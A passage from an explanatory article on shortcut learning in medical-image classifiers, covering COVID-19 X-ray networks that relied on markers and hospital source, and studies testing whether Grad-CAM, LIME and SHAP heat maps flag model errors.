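Each source supplied only one of the two labels, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The difference could be the typeface of a letter on the film, the way an image was cropped, or an arrow an author had drawn for journal readers. An ordinary test could not expose such a shortcut because the test images came from the same two sources.

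Researchers already knew of a milder form of this problem from the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained that network on X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

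The combined score was higher because in about three-quarters of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network can order such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

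Zech and colleagues then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the rise at the original hospitals is clear. The difference was larger in the COVID-19 data, where the corresponding rates were 100% and 0%.

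Zech and colleagues point out that none of this was overfitting in the strict sense. They stopped training when performance on the validation data stopped improving, and they tested the network only on patients it had not trained on.

### Half the performance lost on outside data

DeGrave and colleagues used a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, for external validation. Networks that had done very well on held-back images from the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish one. "Half" presumably refers to performance above guessing, since half of a perfect AUROC would be 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

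The researchers had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, because one research team had published both the positive and negative images, all from the same region. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. Networks trained on the Spanish data also scored well on held-back Spanish images and poorly on the other dataset.

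To test whether the main network's many layers gave it too much capacity, DeGrave and colleagues tried a simpler neural network and a logistic regression that used 1,024 general-purpose image features. The drop was just as large. This would be expected if the problem was in the data, because a letter in the corner of an image is as useful to a simple model as to a complex one. Janizek told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect, whereas better data had a large one.

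Another possible explanation was that the two datasets labeled COVID-19 differently. Doctors tend to publish X-rays in which the disease is visible, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. To test this, the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

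### Three ways of finding the shortcut

The outside data had shown that the networks relied on something that differed between hospitals, but not what it was. DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted *laterality markers* (letters or tokens that mark the patient's left or right side), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to diagnose COVID-19. The edges probably reflected differences in how patients were positioned and whether the X-rays passed through them from the front or the back.

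The team then made *counterfactual images*, which are images altered to show what would change a model's answer. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network edits images while another is trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones. The first network learned to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and a second editing network learned the reverse. Training also required that an image converted one way and then back match the original, which discouraged needless changes.

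The edited images had cloudier lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, so a network could in principle learn the disease from these data. But the markers and the brightness at the borders had often changed too. When the researchers gave the edited images to the original classifiers, the classifiers reliably changed their answers, which shows that the edits included most of what they relied on. Because the lungs, markers and borders had changed together, this test couldn't show which edit mattered.

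In the third probe, the researchers changed one feature of an image at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the network's output. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images.

A network might react to the unnatural edges that any pasted rectangle leaves, so as a control the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The output is in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds that the patient has COVID-19, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

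| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image placed on the positive one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image placed on the negative one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

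If the network gave a healthy patient a 0.01% chance of having COVID-19, a change as large as the one in the second row would raise that estimate to 99%.

The swap is stronger evidence than the saliency maps because it doesn't depend on a method for estimating importance. That method can be wrong, and even an accurate map that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the network responded to disease or to the scanner's exposure setting. In the swap, the network's prediction changes although the patient's lungs stay the same. The figures in the table come from individual images, however, so they show that the networks used markers but not how much the markers contributed to their accuracy. The test also covers only features that somebody thinks to move, and the maps were useful here for choosing which to try.

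### Shortcuts that work at the second hospital

DeGrave and colleagues argue that external validation is not enough, because a shortcut may also work at the hospital that supplies the outside data. Their example is the patient's sex. If men make up a larger share of the positive patients at both hospitals, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The team trained networks to identify sex from X-rays and found that they also performed well on outside images. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) obtained an AUROC of 0.96 for the same task in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*.

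A short calculation shows how much this could matter. For a model that recognises sex perfectly and gives every man the same high score and every woman the same low one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of men among positives − share of men among negatives) / 2

If men are 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives at both hospitals, a model that predicts from sex alone has an AUROC of 0.60 at each. It passes external validation with no drop in score, although it has used no evidence of disease. But 0.60 is a poor score, and an AUROC of 0.80 would require men to be 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. Sex alone is therefore unlikely to explain a very good result on outside data, though it could add to a mediocre one.

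A tester who suspects this shortcut can also find it without an explanation method, by calculating the AUROC separately for men and women. The model in the example would score 0.5 in each group. The argument is therefore stronger against an external validation that reports only an overall score than against one that also reports subgroup results, and it is strongest for shortcuts that nobody suspects.

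DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and they attribute part of the rest to shortcuts that also worked on that data. They didn't show that the COVID-19 networks used the patient's sex. There is better evidence that the networks used the patient's position, because moving the shoulders in the X-rays changed the output and positions differed in similar ways in both datasets. It is unknown how much of the remaining half came from position.

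Chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a clearer example. A network can detect the treatment instead of the condition, much as the first Epic alarm responded to antibiotic orders. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks on one public collection of X-rays and tested them on that collection and on the NIH's. On the first collection, the AUROC was 0.85 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.77 when none did. On the NIH images, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

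The shortcut also worked at the second hospital. The network scored 0.74 in an external validation with equal numbers of patients with and without drains. This score overstates how well it would do on undiagnosed patients. Some of the difference in performance between the two groups may arise because patients with drains had more obvious lung damage.

Some correlations of this kind are not faults. Jabbour and colleagues note that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that uses age may do better everywhere. But doctors already know their patient's age and sex, and they order an X-ray to learn something else.

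### How few of the models were fit for use

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from the first nine months of 2020 that described a new model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They examined 62 in detail and judged that none was of potential clinical use. The University of Cambridge (2021) announced that this conclusion applied to more than 300 models, but that figure includes papers the team had excluded for not documenting their methods well enough.

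The preprint of the review (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) describes 61 papers. Sixteen compared X-rays of adults with COVID-19 to a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a network could do well by telling children from adults. Only 13 papers reported an external validation, and in one of those the researchers had unknowingly tested their model on images from its training data. That mistake was easy to make because people had merged public collections and republished them under new names, creating what the reviewers call "Frankenstein datasets".

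The review also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

Roberts and colleagues also warn of "community-wide overfitting". If many teams compete for the best score on one public dataset, the winning model will rank first partly because it happens to suit that dataset, even if each team has kept its own test data separate. This is closer to strict overfitting than the hospital shortcuts are. Roberts and colleagues also faulted papers for small samples, poor documentation and missing external tests, so their review doesn't show that all 62 models had learned shortcuts.

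### The same weakness in skin-cancer products

Some approved products also respond to irrelevant features. Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial neural network, scores photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Some skin photographs have dark corners because the magnifying instrument leaves a round field of view. Researchers digitally added such corners to photographs of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions, so each lesion served as its own control. Small and medium corners made little difference, but large ones reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms from 6 to 21.

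The AUROC barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.962. The dark corners raised the scores of both benign and malignant lesions, so their ranking stayed the same while more benign lesions crossed the fixed threshold. Anyone who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues added scale bars, the small rulers that appear in some skin photographs, to images and tested them on an approved classifier that had trained on more than 150,000 images. Four kinds of scale bar reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the classifier flagged every benign lesion. An earlier study, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite it as showing that such marks can reverse a network's answer.

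These experiments show that the products reacted to features unrelated to cancer. They don't establish that those features predicted cancer in the training data, as a shortcut in the full sense would.

### Finding and removing shortcuts

Scanners also differ in contrast and sharpness, so removing the markers from X-rays doesn't solve the problem. These differences affect the whole image and can't be isolated by swapping a patch. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, devised a way to look for these differences before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups, changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since none of these patients was ill, the network could learn only the change they had made. They then tested it on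 COVID-19 datasets. If it could separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative X-rays, the two must have differed in contrast or sharpness.

On COVIDx, a public dataset, the detectors reached AUROCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets that medical professionals compiled, they scored close to 0.5. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. A network trained on positives and negatives from the same hospitals and the same months scored 0.78 on its own test and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

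Collecting X-rays with both labels at one institution is therefore the most direct remedy, although performance can still vary within that institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network from a single institution scored 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set covered most of the same period but ended almost a year later.

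When researchers can't get better data, they can try to correct the model. Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without a skew in age. They then froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer to detect heart failure on data in which the ill patients were mostly older. On a group of patients without that skew, the network's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The method requires a related task with data that lack the skew.

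In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) found that a single dataset can contain several shortcuts, each affecting different images, which an average heat map would blur together. To locate these shortcuts, they sorted images by the regions that appeared to support one, and found groups with unusually high error rates in chest X-rays, skin photographs and other images. Suppressing those regions inside the trained network and amplifying the relevant ones generally narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups of patients. The method requires the auditor to name a suspected attribute, such as sex, and to have labels for it.

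One possible correction is to penalise a network during training whenever its heat map highlights the wrong part of the image. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on pictures of clothes to which they had added artificial shortcuts. The penalties raised the share of the heat map that fell on the clothes by an average of up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, for example by removing the background, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This helped less when the shortcut was a tint over the whole picture, which resembles the problem of contrast in X-rays.

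Earlier comparisons of correction methods had mixed results, and in some, ordinary training did just as well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-implemented five methods and tested them under harder conditions, with little data and a shortcut that was almost always present. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent one adds generated counterfactual images to the training data. For example, a healthy patient's X-ray with a "positive" marker would be labelled healthy. Bender had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

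The other four methods require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. People rarely have time to label them all, and an automatic tool that groups similar heat maps worked poorly when images without the shortcut were rare. Delzer and Bender also found that this rarity made it hard to choose a method's settings. If only two positive validation images lack the shortcut, measured accuracy on such images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to distinguish a good correction from a lucky one.

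## Whether heat maps and feature scores reveal a model's errors

In the COVID-19 study, saliency maps gave researchers an early clue that their networks relied on markers and image borders. Developers also offer such maps for the harder task of catching individual errors. The software displays a heat map beside each prediction, on the assumption that a doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong part of the image. This can work only if wrong predictions tend to come with less sensible explanations than correct ones. A large study in November 2026 tested whether this is true for three widely used methods (Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP). That study and the other experiments below used research models, not products in use.

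### How Grad-CAM works

A *convolutional network* slides small filters across an image. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called *feature maps*, each with high values where a particular pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed how to turn these grids into a heat map for one class, such as "enlarged heart":

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps and the score for the class.
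2. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much the class score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. The average is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero.

In symbols, with Aₖ(u) for the value of feature map k at cell u and αₖ for its weight:

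heat(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u))

Suppose two feature maps have four cells each. The first has the values 4, 0, 0, 2 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has the values 0, 5, 0, 1 and a weight of −0.4. The weighted totals for the cells are 2.0, −2.0, 0 and 0.6. Negative totals are set to zero in the heat map, which becomes 2.0, 0, 0, 0.6 and so omits the evidence against the class in the second cell.

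The software then stretches the grid over the original image. The grid is often only 10 or 14 cells wide, so the map can show a region of the chest but not the outline of a small nodule.

### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without access to a model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. For an image, LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a sum in which the presence of each patch adds a fixed amount to the output, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest amounts are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

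Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered to each prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also note that LIME can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because it explains a prediction by selecting patches of the image, and the tint covers the whole picture.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for a given person and its expected output without any information about them.

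Suppose a model estimates the risk that a borrower will default. Its output is 0.10 with no features, 0.30 with income alone, 0.20 with age alone and 0.60 with both. How much a feature adds depends on whether it comes first or second, so the rule averages over both orders:

| Order | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Age, then income | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
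| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The starting value and the two credits add up to the model's output: 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60. Income alone adds 0.20 and age alone adds 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

With M features, the value for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

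The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the model is given only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up a credit for each feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The credits must sum to the model's output, an absent feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every case.

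The proof doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). A model built for income and age can't run without an income, so SHAP averages its output over many possible incomes. Ideally these would be incomes that people of the borrower's age have. Programs often draw them from the whole dataset because that is easier, which can pair a 19-year-old with a retired executive's pension. The explanation then depends partly on the model's output for people who don't exist. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature. The 66 features of Epic's second sepsis model would give about 74 billion billion sets, so programs usually rely on samples or shortcuts in the calculation.

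### A test at three sites

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the NIH's chest X-rays to train a convolutional network and a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. They tested both networks on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford Hospital in California and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each network judged each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, making 303,768 decisions in all.

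A network flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold chosen on NIH data. Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of flags were wrong, so a reliable warning about individual errors would have been useful.

The networks still ranked X-rays well at the new hospitals, but their thresholds transferred badly. On the findings each new site shared with the NIH, the convolutional network's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. At the NIH, the convolutional network flagged 42% of X-rays with edema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it flagged about 0.8% and the transformer flagged none, although both networks still ranked X-rays with edema well above most others. A heat map beside each flag could not have exposed this fault, because the missed cases had no flag. Resetting the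 thresholds on local patients would fix it.

The researchers also checked whether the maps pointed to the right place, counting a hit when the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists outlined. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network's maps and 38.1% for the transformer's. Other radiologists, who marked the most representative point of each finding, had a hit rate of 88.8%. The rate varied greatly by finding. The convolutional network's maps located 96% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi.

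Software can't use that measure on a new patient, since nobody has outlined the disease yet. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used *anatomical enrichment*, which requires only an outline of the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest occupies 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heat, enrichment is 90/60, or 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

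Before the analysis, the researchers hypothesized that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than correct ones, and that adding enrichment to the network's own confidence would help detect errors at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network once the researchers compared its maps on an equal basis. The maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. The convolutional network's shift was still a poor indicator of worse performance, because its rankings had improved in Hanoi.

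The other two hypotheses concern individual errors. In the table, an AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence is the distance between the network's score and the threshold. The last row shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used both confidence and a check of whether an X-ray and its mirror image got similar scores.

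| Convolutional network | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| AUROC of enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Change in AUROC from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

At the two American sites, enrichment identified errors no better than guessing. In Hanoi it did somewhat better, though not as well as confidence. Adding it to the detector there still made the detector worse. The transformer's enrichment stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site. For both networks at every site, the results rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment to a detector tuned at the NIH.

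The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between the convolutional network's heat maps and its errors had reversed. At the NIH, among flags of equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP results shifted in the same direction between the two sites, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

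Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and flags for scarring have diffuse ones. If most heart flags are wrong at one hospital and right at another, concentrated maps will be associated with errors at the first and with correct flags at the second, even if the maps don't help identify which heart flags are wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues analyzed findings separately, enrichment was close to chance at both sites. The NIH's labels may also have contributed, since software had extracted them from written reports and some apparent false alarms were probably real findings.

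Retuning the detector on local labels didn't clearly improve its performance on flags at any site. It helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. But a hospital with enough labelled local cases to retune the detector could use them to reset its thresholds, which would address the larger problem.

Enrichment is a crude measure of whether a heat map makes sense. A map centred on a chest drain would score well, although the drain is a shortcut. The study also used no human readers, and a radiologist might notice something that the ratio doesn't capture. Even so, doctors who are told to check that a heat map "looks right" make a similar judgement, and the maps for most of the convolutional network's wrong flags would have passed that check.

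### Why a wrong flag can have a sensible map

For some networks, arithmetic explains much of this result. The convolutional network calculates a class score by averaging its last feature maps over the image, multiplying each average by a weight, adding them up and adding a constant b. If M(u) is the weighted total at cell u, before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, and n is the number of cells, then:

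score = b + (1/n) Σ M(u)

A heat map divides the model's score among the parts of the image. The model gives a confident false alarm when it finds strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is in a true case. The map shows where the evidence is but can't show whether it was misleading.

The transformer doesn't calculate its score in this way, and its maps were no more useful. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to transformers, but LIME and SHAP did no better on that network, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54.

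### Tests with known answers

A map could also fail because it doesn't describe the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this that are still in use. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights erase everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't describe it. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

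Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which traces influence back through the network but discards negative signals, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. Other methods gave mixed results. With *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients as an image fades in from black, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, so someone judging by eye could have thought the map was still good. But whether each pixel counted for or against the answer no longer bore any relation to the original map.

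*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the answer. The results probably differed because, when an image has one prominent object, good and bad methods have much the same thing to highlight. Failing the test on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a method will fail on others.

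Passing the weight test has limited value too. Both of Chapagai's networks passed, with almost no correlation between the trained and randomised Grad-CAM maps. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Feature salience* reports a more demanding test, in which the researchers planted a shortcut and so knew whether a network had learned it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

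All the methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average area in every group, including the networks trained without watermarks. If the explanations had reflected what the networks learned, the area should have received a much higher score in the first group than in the others. The presence of a watermark in a test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while at most 3% depended on whether the watermark had been a useful or an irrelevant clue in training.

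A second experiment changed the overall brightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. Most methods assigned more importance to brightness in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had predicted the class during training. The researchers also repeated the watermark test with the colour scale inverted, so that dark pixels had high numbers and light pixels low ones. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but under one version of SHAP the watermark lowered the importance of the area it covered instead of raising it.

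These results cast doubt on a well-known success for heat maps, in which researchers found that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The watermark did appear mostly on horse pictures, but a map would probably have highlighted it even if it had been just as common on the other pictures. The same reasoning would then have led the researchers to conclude wrongly that the network relied on it.

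The experiments covered five methods, including a gradient-based form of SHAP, but not Grad-CAM or LIME. A map that highlights a watermark can still be accurate. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the pictures had them, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermarks affected their outputs. But it would be a mistake to conclude from such a map that a network had learned to use the watermark as a clue.

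In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began with the assumption that a network with better-placed heat maps would generalise better. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays in which 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from one direction, then tested them on X-rays in which the pattern was reversed. They compared ordinary training with methods that discourage a network from using anything outside the area that experts had marked. Overlap is the area marked by both the heat map and the experts, divided by the area marked by either.

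| Training method | AUROC on the reversed test | Overlap with experts' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for heat outside the marked area | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty if scrambling the pixels outside the marked area changes the network's internal values | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The network with the best-placed heat maps did no better than guessing, while the one that generalised best had worse-placed maps than a network trained in the ordinary way. On artificial images with a shortcut in a separate corner, better-placed maps did go with better generalisation. The results on real X-rays may have differed because the direction of the X-ray changes the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can detect it from inside the marked area. The datasets were small and the reversal was extreme, so these results are evidence against relying on a link between map placement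 and generalisation, but they don't prove that it never exists.

### What people do with explanations

Even an accurate explanation helps only if its reader acts on it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the snow-dependent wolf classifier on 20 photographs to find out whether people would notice the fault. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

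Clinicians responded very differently in a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, along with their X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, and about half also saw image-based explanations.

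| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have helped modestly, but they didn't fully offset the harm.

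The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to reject such evidence.

The studies may have reached different results because they set different tasks. Ribeiro's students knew about misleading correlations, and the researchers asked them directly whether the classifier would work and how it told the animals apart. Jabbour's clinicians, like doctors on a ward, had a patient to diagnose, and judging the model was an extra task.

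### The case for validation instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. A heat map over a lung shows where the model responded but not what it responded to, so the doctor has to supply the reason. Someone trained to find disease in lungs will tend to supply a medical one. The explanation can therefore increase trust without justifying it. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

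On this view, patients need an accurate model that improves their care, and both accuracy and benefit can be measured without an explanation. Medicine already accepts drugs that work for unknown reasons if trials show they are safe and effective. Demanding an explanation could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose a less accurate model. Evidence since 2021 mostly strengthens this case. The networks' confidence was a better indicator of errors than heat maps were, and comparing the networks' answers with radiologists' labels revealed the failed edema threshold.

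Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that nobody has to choose between explanation and validation. They accept that every model needs thorough validation, but point out that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. An explanation that reveals an implausible model early could save the cost of a trial. Explanations could also help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance in a trial.

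They also argue that the objection about missing reasons applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Entries in a medical record are meaningful to a doctor, who can compare a glucose level included in an explanation, for example, with other evidence. Doctors who notice odd reasons in individual cases can report them, and a pattern of reports may reveal a fault that affects everyone.

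The two sides disagree less about faults of that kind than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues note that Ghassemi's paper accepts that explanations can be useful at the level of a whole model. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to show doctors explanations as a check on single predictions, and on that question the 2026 results favour Ghassemi's position.

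An intensive-care model shows how an audit can help. The model predicted deaths from a large database of hospital records, using inputs that researchers had not selected in advance. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that a closer look found a visit from a priest to be a strong predictor of imminent death. Such visits reflect what staff and families already expect, much as antibiotic orders reflected doctors' suspicions in the first Epic alarm. Using them would have improved the model's score in a test on more patients from the same hospital. But its estimates could be badly wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed or the model were used at a hospital with different customs.

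Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal such a fault to people without technical training. They trained two classifiers to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in old internet discussion groups. The first scored 94.0% on held-back posts, but it relied on accidental features of the data, such as the word "Posting" in the header, which appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People recruited online, who knew only the basics of religion, compared explanations for a few posts and usually picked the second classifier as the one that would work better in the real world, even though the first had the higher score on held-back posts.

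This is good evidence that explanations can sometimes predict which model will generalise, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose a dataset with a known flaw, the features were ordinary words, and "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with belief in God. The watermark experiments show that, with images, an auditor who relied on heat maps alone would also raise false alarms.

The auditor can settle such a case by changing the suspicious feature and retesting the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. In the cat and dog experiment, the watermark had similar importance in the heat maps whether or not it had been a useful clue in training. But removing it from the test pictures lowered the AUROC of the networks that had learned the shortcut from 0.92 to 0.86, while the AUROC of networks trained with watermarks equally common in cat and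 dog pictures stayed at 0.89.

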